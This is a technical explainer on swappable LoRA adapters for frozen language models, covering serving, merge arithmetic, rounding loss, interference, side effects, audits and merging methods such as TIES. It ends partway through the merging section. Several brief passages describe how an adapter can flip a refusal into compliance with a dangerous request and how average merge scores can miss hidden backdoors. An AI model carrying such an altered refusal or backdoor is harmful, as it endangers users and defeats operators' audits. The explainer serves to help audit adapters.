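# Swappable adapters on a frozen language model: how they combine, how they interfere, and how to check what each one changes

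## What an adapter is and how one is swapped for another

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes how a large language model behaves while the model's own weights stay fixed. Developers can attach an adapter, remove it, exchange it for another or add several together, so the same model can answer a shop's customers for one user and write software for the next. This takes few resources and is now common. Much less is known about what happens when someone combines adapters that different people trained separately, and about how well anyone can check that an adapter changes only what its maker intended. Both questions depend on the arithmetic of how an adapter acts on a model.

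### From fine-tuning to adapters

A language model turns text into numbers, does arithmetic on them and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The constants in that arithmetic are called weights. A large model has billions of them, most of them in rectangular tables called matrices. The arithmetic runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, multiplies it by the layer's weight matrices and, after some further steps, passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the other tokens, and a feedforward block works on each token separately.

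Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly comparing its predictions with real text and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a narrower collection of text, such as a support desk's past conversations. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, so the result is a second model as big as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates the storage this requires for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions take 35 terabytes.

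An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a language model and trained while the model's original weights stay frozen. The frozen model is called the base model. Some people use "adapter" only for one particular design, but *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses it for any method that trains few weights and keeps them modular. This report uses the broader sense.

The bottleneck adapter came first. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) put two small modules into every layer of BERT, a text model from Google. Each module reduces a token's vector of d numbers to a much shorter list of m numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the list back to d numbers and adds the result to the module's input. The design is named for its narrow middle. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the adapted models scored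 80.0 on average against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained weights per task. For nine tasks, the shared BERT and all the adapters together had 1.3 times as many weights as one BERT, compared with nine times as many for full fine-tuning.

Bottleneck adapters slow a model down because they add steps that the processor must run in sequence. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium, a smaller OpenAI model, on one short input at a time, two versions of the design increased the time for each pass by 21% and 30%. With 32 longer inputs at once, the slowdown was only 2% to 3%, so it mostly affects live services that answer people one by one.

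In prefix methods, the developer instead trains a sequence of artificial vectors and puts it before the user's text to steer what follows. These vectors take up positions that the text could have used. Hu and colleagues also found prefix tuning hard to optimise, and its performance did not rise steadily as they trained more weights.

### The LoRA formula

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the commonest kind of adapter. It adds no new stage to a layer and takes no room in the input. It changes the matrices that are already there. For a weight matrix W₀ of the base model, the adapted matrix is

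W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Suppose W₀ has d rows and k columns, so it turns a vector of k numbers into one of d numbers. Then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where r is far smaller than d or k. A reduces an input x to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers, the size of the layer's output. The number r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the output. At rank 16, the adapter's contribution to that matrix's output is always a weighted sum of the same 16 columns of B.

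The constant α sets the strength of the change. Dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the other training settings when a developer tries a different rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept that value. The whole added term, ΔW = (α/r)BA, is the weight update.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model, which already works. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the correction that training computes for B has A as a factor and the correction for A has B as a factor. With A random, B changes at the first step and A starts changing at the second.

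A matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models of seven or eight billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, so there are 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.78% of the full matrix. Doubling the rank doubles that count. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, which gave an adapter of 35 megabytes. The base model and a hundred such adapters take up 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies of the model would take up 35 terabytes.

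That 0.78% measures only what the developer trains and stores. The product BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix, generally with no zeros, so the adapter changes all 16.8 million entries of W₀, though only in sixteen directions. A small adapter file is therefore no evidence of a small change in behaviour.

The explanation for why so few directions are enough is partly conjecture. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the weight change a task requires has a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried on GPT-3. They reported results equal to or better than full fine-tuning. However, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that models trained with LoRA often produce lower-quality output than fully fine-tuned ones, and that the company Thinking Machines claims to have an implementation that closes the gap.

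### Swapping, merged and unmerged

For example, a software firm might train two LoRA adapters on one base model: a support adapter for answering customers' questions about orders and refunds, and a coding adapter for the firm's engineers.

Hu and colleagues describe the swap as a subtraction and an addition. While the support adapter is in use, the server holds W₀ + BA in memory, where B and A are the support adapter's matrices (the factor α/r is omitted for brevity). To switch to the coding adapter, the server recomputes BA and subtracts it, which recovers W₀ apart from a rounding error. It then adds the coding adapter's product, B′A′. It repeats this for every matrix the adapters modify. The server moves only the adapters' small matrices and can leave the base model in the processor's memory.

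This is merged use, in which the server adds the weight update to the base weights. The merged matrix has the same size as W₀, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the base. But the server can run only the support adapter or the coding adapter at any one time. If ten customers and one engineer send requests in the same second, somebody has to wait, or the firm has to pay for a second full copy of the model. Hu and colleagues listed this among LoRA's limitations and only briefly mentioned the alternative, keeping the update separate from the base weights, for cases where delay did not matter much.

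The alternative is unmerged use. The server leaves W₀ alone and computes the two parts of the output separately:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

In exact arithmetic the answer is the same, but the first term now uses the same matrix, W₀, for every user. The server can therefore stack the vectors of all eleven users, multiply the stack by W₀ once, and then add to each user's result the small term from that user's own adapter. Batching saves time because most of the time it takes to generate a token is spent reading the weights from memory, and once the processor has read them, it can apply them to many vectors in little more time than it needs for one.

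Two systems from 2023 made it practical to serve many adapters at once. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) wrote a routine for the graphics processor (GPU) that handles requests for different adapters together. They reported twelve times the throughput of existing serving systems, with two milliseconds of extra delay per token. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) served thousands of adapters from a single GPU. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs, while predicting from the queue which ones the next batch will need.

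Memory still limits how many adapters a server can hold. LoRA adapters for large models are now much bigger than 35 megabytes. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical one at about 1% of the model's size, and in its example each adapter takes two gigabytes, so five hundred take a terabyte. Adapters on the GPU share its memory with the base weights and with the cache of intermediate results that the server keeps for every conversation in progress, as *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes. Operators therefore limit how many adapters are loaded at once. In the serving software Ray, for example, the operator sets a maximum for each copy of the model, and once it is reached, Ray replaces the least recently used adapter when a new one is needed, according to Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment*.

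The slowdown from adapters has become more noticeable lately because compressing the base model speeds up the base but not the adapter. At rank 64, an adapter adds only about 3% to the multiplications for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Yet Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, found that one such adapter added 16% to the delay of a single request on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, using the default adapter routines of the serving engine vLLM. The added delay was 26% when they stored the base weights in 8 bits each instead of 16, and 43% with a 4-bit format. The adapter runs as a chain of small programs, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. On one current GPU, the chain takes about 13 microseconds per matrix, although reading A and B takes about one.

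Tran and Yu overlap the two computations, which cuts the time per token by up to 24% compared with vLLM's fastest configuration, so the slowdown is partly due to implementation. Merging is a poor way to avoid it on a compressed base. The few values that a 4-bit or 8-bit format can represent are far apart, and any change smaller than half the gap between them is lost when the server rounds the merged matrix.

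These methods all work only with LoRA. Serving engines that batch LoRA adapters reject adapters of other designs, as *Scute* (2026) points out, and converting those adapters to LoRA reduces accuracy or takes more memory. *Scute* describes a modified routine that serves adapters of five designs in one batch. Until engines adopt a similar routine, a developer who wants cheap hosting has a good reason to choose LoRA.

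### Who serves many adapters on one base

According to *LoRA Adapters*, in the documentation for the open-source software vLLM, a client requests an adapter by giving its name in place of a model's name. The server handles the request in parallel with requests for the base model and other adapters, so the firm's customers and engineers would each see what appears to be their own model. An operator can also load and unload adapters while the server runs, or replace one with new weights under the same name. The vLLM developers warn that runtime loading is a security risk and should not be used in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

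vLLM currently allows only one LoRA adapter per prompt. Some models that handle sound and images come with a separate adapter for each. If a prompt contains both kinds of input and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither adapter. Swapping adapters is routine in vLLM, but anyone who wants two to act on the same prompt has to combine their weights beforehand.

Amazon runs vLLM for customers of its cloud services SageMaker AI and Bedrock. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Maddix Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the commercial benefit with five customers who each use a tenth of a dedicated GPU and could share a single one. The test model, GPT-OSS 20B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, so an adapter needs its own small matrices inside every expert.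 In the first version, users waited ten times as long for the first token as they did with the base model alone. After considerable tuning, with eight adapters of rank 32 loaded in parallel, the wait was 124 milliseconds and the output was 171 tokens per second. Amazon took these measurements on its own product.

Other organizations also support or use multi-adapter serving. LMSYS (2026), which develops the rival engine SGLang, lists it among the features it supports for the Inkling model, and *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* describes clusters with hundreds of adapters at an unnamed "Company X" and at other cloud providers. Thinking Machines sells a training service, Tinker, on which customers also train LoRA adapters on shared base models. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* attributes Tinker's efficiency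 to the same technique of batching different users' requests together.

Apple tried swappable adapters on phones and computers but has since dropped them. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) announced that app developers could fine-tune LoRA adapters for the language model that Apple ships with its operating systems. Apps would share one base model on the device, and each would bring its own adapter of about 160 megabytes, according to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*. But Apple kept updating the base model, and developers had to train a new adapter for each version. The final release of the training toolkit does not work with version 27 of the operating systems or later. When a developer asked for a new toolkit in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27", with no reason given.

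An adapter has to be retrained for a new base model because its weight update is a correction to one particular W₀. Adding the update to a different base matrix of the same shape gives a matrix that nobody has trained or tested, and the addition raises no error.

Few figures exist on how often people use several adapters at once. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) gives one production count from image generation, where users like to combine a style with a character. It found that 77.7% of requests used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used several, so about one in fourteen requests with any adapter used more than one. Language services may well differ, and if a service allows only one adapter per prompt, a count of requests would miss combinations merged in advance.

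### Interference, intended scope, side effects and audits

The firm with the support adapter and the coding adapter can run into two different kinds of trouble.

Suppose a firm wants one assistant that can both calm a customer and fix the customer's script, so it adds the weight updates from its support and coding adapters to the base model. In this invented example, the coding adapter solves 70 of 100 test problems alone but only 61 when combined with the support adapter. The nine lost problems are interference, meaning a loss of performance on a task caused by the presence of other adapters. The right comparison is with the coding adapter alone. If the base model solves 50 problems, a firm that compared the combination only with the base would see an improvement and miss the loss.

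Houlsby and colleagues wrote that in their design "the tasks do not interact", because the shared weights stay frozen. This is fair for the use they had in mind, where each request passes through only one adapter. The support adapter's weights then play no part when an engineer asks for code. The assurance no longer holds once somebody adds the two adapters' updates together. It also never covered the second kind of problem, which a single adapter can cause by itself.

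The intended scope of an adapter is the set of inputs and behaviours it is supposed to change. For the support adapter, the inputs are customers' questions about orders and refunds, and the behaviours are following the firm's policies and keeping a polite tone. If the adapter makes the model promise refunds that the policy forbids, it has gone outside its scope, even though it was made for those inputs. The matrices A and B don't record the scope, so someone has to write it down. Otherwise the firm will have trouble deciding later whether a given change is a fault.

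A side effect is a change from the base model's behaviour that falls outside the adapter's intended scope, whether or not anyone wanted it. With the support adapter attached, the model might give curt answers to medical questions, or comply with a dangerous request that the base model refuses. It might also write better Spanish, because many of the firm's customers write in Spanish. Removing the adapter removes these side effects, but they are present in every request that uses it, however cleanly the server swaps adapters.

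An audit is an attempt to find out what an adapter changes. The firm could test behaviour by sending the same thousand prompts to the base model with and without the support adapter and comparing the answers. It could instead examine the numbers in A and B, or the activations, which are the intermediate vectors the model computes as it runs. The findings apply only to that pair of matrices on that base model. The firm has to audit again if the operator loads new weights under the old name, as vLLM permits, or if the supplier updates the base model.

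## What the mathematics guarantees

Arithmetic settles a few questions about adapters without an audit. A server can recover the base model exactly by removing an adapter, if it removes it in the right way. Two weight updates add exactly at any single matrix, but their effects on the whole model's behaviour need not add. Neither the rank of an update nor the size of its numbers puts a useful limit on what it changes.

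### Removal in real numbers and in stored numbers

In real arithmetic, (W₀ + ΔW) − ΔW = W₀ for any adapter. But a computer stores each weight with limited precision. Many language models use bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are 0.0078125 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.00390625 apart between 0.5 and 1. When a server merges an adapter, it must round each new weight to the nearest value the format can hold.

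Suppose one weight of the base model is exactly 1.0 and the support adapter adds 0.003 to it. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to 1.0078125, the next value the server can store, so the weight stays at 1.0. To remove the adapter, the server subtracts 0.003 and gets 0.997. The available values are closer together below 1.0, and the nearest one to 0.997 is 0.99609375, so the server stores that instead of the original 1.0.

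Attaching the same adapter again brings the weight back to 1.0, and removing it again gives 0.99609375, so the error does not grow in this case. But if a server swaps many adapters, each one is added to the weights that remained after the previous one was removed, and nothing guarantees that the errors cancel.

The server can avoid the problem by keeping a clean copy of the base weights and reloading it instead of subtracting. It can also leave the adapter unmerged, so that it never writes to W₀ and removes the adapter by no longer computing the term (α/r)BAx. Either way, the base weights are identical to the originals, bit for bit. A conversation already in progress must be handled separately, because the server's cache still holds vectors computed with the adapter attached.

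Keeping a clean copy of the original weights solves only the problem of removing the adapter. While the adapter is merged, the model still runs on rounded weights, so it differs from the one the developer trained. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this difference for an adapter on a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA Nemotron model. An update must be about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size to move that weight to the next BF16 value, and only 2.6% of the weights moved. Merging removed 66% of the update's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The remaining update also pointed in a different direction, with a cosine similarity to the trained update of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The adapter was deliberately small, and larger updates lose less. As training enlarged this adapter's update,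 the share of the norm that survived merging rose from 7% after five steps to 38% at the end.

The rounding can change a model's answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained LoRA adapters on two small language models and set a limit in advance on how much the merged and unmerged results could differ. When they merged the adapters in BF16, 48 of the 51 trained models exceeded that limit. *Sol-H3* (2026) compares storage formats in a video model. For a single input at a single step of generation, the merged model's prediction differed from the unmerged model's by 35% with BF16 weights and by 6% with 32-bit weights. Running the unmerged adapter at 32-bit precision also shifted the prediction by 6%, so the remaining gap probably comes from the precision of the arithmetic and not from merging.

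The losses are worse when the base model is quantised, meaning that it stores its weights in fewer bits, usually eight or four. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, 93% of the update's norm disappeared, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports that the median update to a 4-bit model was 45 to 200 times too small to move a weight to the next value it could store. In two comparisons, the merged models scored 75.6 and 74.4, while their base models scored 74.0 and 73.9. These differences are within the margin of error. Subtracting the adapter would restore such a base perfectly, but only because the adapter had hardly taken effect.

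Quantising the base does not weaken an unmerged adapter, but leaving the adapter unmerged makes the model slower, as Tran and Yu measured. An adapter trained on the 16-bit weights is also then applied to a W₀ slightly different from the one it was trained on. Sandha and colleagues instead round the merged weights at every training step, so that training optimises the weights users will run.

### Adding updates at one matrix

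At a single matrix, two updates combine exactly. For any input x,

(W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x = W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x

For a given x, each adapter contributes the same amount whether or not the other is there. This is still true if the developer first multiplies each update by a merge coefficient λ.

The sum of two LoRA updates is a LoRA update. Stacking A₁ on top of A₂ and placing B₁ beside B₂ gives two larger matrices whose product is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), which concerns an image model, uses this construction for weighted sums and reports a largest discrepancy of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ across the three layers checked. The same construction with a minus sign subtracts one adapter from another, as in *Constitutional adapters* (2026).

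An adapter that combines several others exactly may need a rank as high as the sum of their ranks, which is 32 for two adapters of rank 16 and 160 for ten. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) cuts the combined update back to the original rank by keeping only its strongest directions, so the result is approximate.

Some developers average the As and the Bs separately, which keeps the rank at r but gives a different answer. The practice is common in federated learning, where several parties train on their own private data and send only their adapters to a central server. According to *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), the parties need an A and a B to go on training, and they cannot recover these from an averaged product. For two adapters, the average of the products is

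½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

while the product of the averages is

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

The cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ each pair one adapter's input directions with the other's output directions, although nobody trained the two together. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these terms "chimeric" because they match no adapter that any party could have produced.

Averaging the factors of two adapters separately can erase a change that averaging their products would keep. Let B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0), B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ and A₂ = (0, 1), where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The first adapter adds the first number of the input to the first number of the output, and the second adapter does the same for the second number. The correct average, taken over the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, is diag(0.5, 0.5), a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Averaging the factors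 first and then multiplying them gives a matrix with 0.25 in every entry. For the input (1, −1), the correct matrix adds (0.5, −0.5) to the output, while the other adds (0, 0).

The product of the averaged factors also depends on which signs training happens to give B₂ and A₂. Reversing both signs leaves the product of B₂ and A₂ unchanged, so the second adapter behaves exactly as before. But the product of the averaged factors becomes 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it.

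Averaging the factors B and A separately across m adapters produces m² products, of which only m belong to real adapters. For ten adapters, 90 of the 100 terms are cross terms, and each real update has a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) therefore recommends merging the products BA. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) keeps the averaged factors for further training and adds the difference between the exact average update and their product to the frozen weights. This restores the exact average but changes the base model that everyone shares.

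### Why effects stop adding

A model applies nonlinear functions between one matrix and the next. A simple one is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the input to one ReLU is −1.5 in the base model, and each of two adapters adds 1 to it.

| Adapters attached | Input to ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | 0 |
| First only | −0.5 | 0 |
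| Second only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The updates add exactly before the ReLU, but their effects after it do not. Each adapter alone leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tested them separately might wrongly expect the pair to leave it unchanged too.

The interaction measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. Write θ₀ for all the base weights, Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two adapters' updates across the whole model, and f for the output on some input. The interaction is

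f(θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − f(θ₀ + Δ₁) − f(θ₀ + Δ₂) + f(θ₀)

In the ReLU case this is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. The interaction can also be negative. If the base input is 0 and the adapters add 1 and −1, the first alone raises the output to 1 and the second alone leaves it at 0. Together they give 0 because the second adapter cancels the first, so the interaction is −1.

Adapters in different layers can interact even without a ReLU. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1 again. One adapter raises the first multiplier to 2, and another raises the second to 2. Each alone doubles the output, so adding the two effects would triple it, but the pair quadruples it.

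Interaction and interference are different. Zero interaction means that adding the coding adapter to the support adapter changes the output by exactly as much as adding it to the base model. If the coding adapter alone makes answers to customers worse, it may still do so in combination. A nonzero interaction can be an improvement. Testing every pair of adapters can also miss interactions among three. For example, if the base input to a ReLU is −2.5 and three adapters each add 1, any two leave the output at 0, but all three raise it to 0.5. Larger combinations therefore need testing too, and their number grows quickly with the number of adapters.

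Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, applied the idea to pairs of LoRA adapters on language models. They predicted the merged model's logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token) by adding the two adapters' separate effects, then compared the resulting probabilities with the merged model's actual probabilities. They divided the discrepancy by the merged model's distance from the base. On code prompts, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this ratio was six points higher for a coding and a safety adapter than for a coding and a mathematics adapter. On mathematics prompts, the two pairs hardly differed. The amount of interaction between two adapters therefore depends on the inputs used to measure it.

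The gap between the pairs also depended on the prompt format. It fell from 6.9 points to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same public code prompts into the template used in training. They cite a companion study that traces the fall to the denominator of the ratio rather than to the interaction itself. So a firm that tests a merged model only in its training format could miss the problem.

*Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* (2026) approximates the interaction between two small updates, Δ₁ and Δ₂, by expanding the loss (the error that training reduces) around the base weights. To second order, the interaction is Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂, where H, the Hessian, records how the slope of the loss along each weight changes as any weight moves. The approximation fails once the updates are large enough to reach a region where the function behaves differently. In the ReLU example,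 the output is flat around −1.5, so every derivative there is zero and the formula gives an interaction of 0, but the true value is 0.5.

Curvature also determines whether merging can match training on both tasks together. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods under the same kind of approximation. Merging with a single coefficient moves every weight the same fraction of the way from one trained model to the other. Joint training can stay close to the first model where the first task is sensitive to changes and move further where it is not. In this analysis, merging is guaranteed to match joint training only if both tasks' losses have the same curvature in every direction.

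### Orthogonal updates and weight disentanglement

Two vectors are orthogonal if they are perpendicular, meaning their inner product is zero. Orthogonal updates can still interfere. The two small adapters from the averaging example are fully orthogonal, since they read different parts of the input and write to different parts of the output, but the input (1, 1) activates both. If W₀ is zero and the next step computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) from the two outputs, the result is 0 with either adapter alone and 0.5 with both, the same as in the ReLU table.

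If two adapters' outputs are orthogonal at a layer, they cannot cancel each other there, because neither has any component along the other. But the next layer can mix them. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) adds that making only the A matrices orthogonal does not rule out cancellation even within one layer, because the B matrices can still produce outputs in the same directions.

A condition on the data works better. *Dysco* (2026) points out that the second adapter contributes nothing at a layer if A₂h ≈ 0, whatever B₂ is, where h is the vector that reaches the layer on the first task's inputs. If A₂h is exactly zero at every matrix the adapter modifies, with the first adapter attached, the second adapter leaves the model's output on that input unchanged. The guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy the condition, and comparing the two adapters' weights is not enough to confirm that an input does.

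*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for an adapter and the base model. The guarantee holds at one linear layer if the adapter and the base matrix respond to perpendicular sets of input directions. A large trained matrix usually responds at least slightly to almost every direction, so in practice the condition can hold only approximately.

The Hessian formula gives another notion of orthogonality, since the interaction vanishes to second order when Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂ = 0. Ordinary orthogonality is in general neither sufficient nor necessary for this, although *Real-Time Joint Audio-Video Generation by Parallel Adapter Composition* calls it necessary but not sufficient. If the loss has no curvature along Δ₁, then HΔ₁ = 0 and the term vanishes even when the two updates point the same way. Enforcing orthogonality has not always helped in experiments either. Zhang,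 Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, found that enforcing it did not separate the concepts in merged image adapters. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports no significant gain on an image task where ordinary LoRA updates were already fairly orthogonal.

What a developer actually wants is for each adapter to act only on its own inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. Let D₁ and D₂ be the sets of inputs that belong to two tasks, with no input in both. The model is disentangled for the two updates if, for the merge coefficients in use, f(x; θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂) equals

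- f(x; θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁) when x is in D₁,
- f(x; θ₀ + λ₂Δ₂) when x is in D₂,
- f(x; θ₀) when x is in neither.

The first two lines rule out interference, and the third rules out side effects on inputs outside both tasks. The condition is stronger than zero interaction because it also requires each adapter to have no effect on the other's inputs. It does not require the model to be linear. A model can satisfy the condition and still perform badly on both tasks.

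Real models have this property only in part. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks and added all eight updates together. The smallest version kept on average 76.5% of the accuracy that separate fine-tuning had reached, and the largest kept 88.8%. For pairs of tasks, the combined model rarely disagreed with the single-task models near the base weights, but it disagreed more often when both merge coefficients were above 1. Randomly initialised models did not have the property, so it seems to come from pre-training. Each new set of adapters still needs to be measured.

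In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that if two tasks depend on separate internal features of the model, this produces both disentanglement and a certain orthogonality among the base model's weights. The orthogonality is therefore a sign that the features are separate, but does not itself prevent interference. The proof fails when tasks share features, which Liu and colleagues say often happens. It also assumes that the output is a linear function of the weights, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found inaccurate for the CLIP models they fine-tuned.

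Disentanglement requires the tasks to have no inputs in common, so it does not cover a request from an angry customer with a broken script, which belongs to both tasks. The firm wanted to merge its adapters to handle such requests. A theoretical result in *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to pause work on recycling LoRAs, gives some reason to doubt that merging will work for them. Suppose one adapter teaches a model who someone's spouse is, and another teaches it where that spouse was born. In the paper's simplified model, adding the two adapters does not produce the right answer to the question "Where was this person's spouse born?"

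### Why low rank or a small norm does not bound behaviour

Rank limits how many directions an update can act in, but not how strongly it acts or how many inputs it affects. Multiplying B by 1,000, for example, makes the update 1,000 times larger without changing its rank. Even a rank-one update can ruin a model. Suppose every vector that reaches the last matrix has a clearly positive component along some direction v. A rank-one update to that matrix can add a large multiple of that component to one token's score, so that the model produces that token whatever the user types.

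At one layer, the length of ΔWx is at most the norm of ΔW times the length of x, but later layers can enlarge this change. If each of 32 layers can stretch the change by a factor of up to 1.5, the only guarantee for the whole model is that the change grows by a factor of no more than 1.5³², or about 430,000.

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) analyses this amplification in a simplified model of attention and finds that depth can magnify a small disturbance. The amount the model forgets hardly depends on rank when the updates are random, but it does when they are trained, even at a controlled norm. The paper suggests that this is because training favours directions in which the model is unstable. If so, estimates based on random updates of the same size would underestimate forgetting.

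Small changes in scores can also have large consequences, because a model that always picks the highest-scoring token changes its output when a different token takes first place. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) states that an answer flips once a competitor gains more on it than the original margin between them. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the first token of a refusal scores 10.00 and the first token of a compliant answer scores 9.99. An adapter that shifts the difference by 0.02 in favor of the compliant token turns the refusal into compliance, and the model generates every later token from that new beginning.

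*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves a bound on one change in behaviour, the forgetting caused by each training step, assuming that the inputs, the weights and certain derivatives stay within limits. The bound's leading term grows with the learning rate and with the square root of the loss on the new data. But the bound also includes worst-case constants that depend on the model, and for deep networks these are usually too large for the bound to be useful in practice.

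The size of the weight change still has some value as a rough guide. In one of Sandha and colleagues' training runs, checkpoints that had moved further from the base than the released one solved fewer test tasks. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the size of the change did not consistently track forgetting. KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, was a better predictor. Computed on the new task's inputs, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. Computing it requires running the model, so it can't be calculated from A and B alone.

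Even that predictor is unreliable in other settings. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two language models with about seven and eight billion weights. On one dataset, a larger divergence went with more forgetting, as expected, but on the other the correlation was often negative. Each correlation was calculated from only six trained models.

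## Experiments on merging adapters trained for the purpose

Researchers cannot calculate in advance how badly two adapters will interfere, so they measure it. They usually train one adapter per public dataset on the same base model, merge the adapters and test the merged model on every dataset. They report normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of that task's own adapter. In the earlier example, where the coding adapter solves 70 problems alone and 61 in combination, the normalised accuracy is 87%.

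The researchers know what each adapter is for and how well it works alone, so they can measure interference directly. Nobody has hidden anything in these adapters. A high average score is therefore not evidence against a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), or against changes in behaviours that none of the datasets covers.

### Merging one weight at a time

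The simplest merge adds all the weight updates to the base weights. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, multiplies the sum by a merge coefficient first:

W = W₀ + λ(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …)

TIES is designed to handle conflicts between adapters in three steps. Suppose the support and coding adapters change the same four weights by the amounts in the first two rows of this table.

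| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support adapter alone | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Coding adapter alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain sum | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| TIES, keeping half | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MagMax | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

TIES first trims each update to its largest entries. If it keeps half, the support adapter's update becomes (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) and the coding adapter's becomes (0.4, 0.9, 0, 0). It then chooses a sign for each weight by adding the remaining entries. The second weight's sign is positive because −0.6 + 0.9 is positive. Finally, it averages only the entries that have the chosen sign, which gives 0.6 for the first weight and 0.9 for the second, and multiplies the result by a merge coefficient, here 1.

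The second weight shows the drawback of this rule. The support adapter alone lowers that weight by 0.6. Task arithmetic raises it by 0.15, while TIES discards the support adapter's change and raises the weight by the coding adapter's full 0.9. TIES also discards the support adapter's change of 0.5 to the fourth weight, although the coding adapter moves that weight in the same direction.

For each weight, MagMax keeps the largest change found in any of the models. It was designed for models fine-tuned on one task after another.

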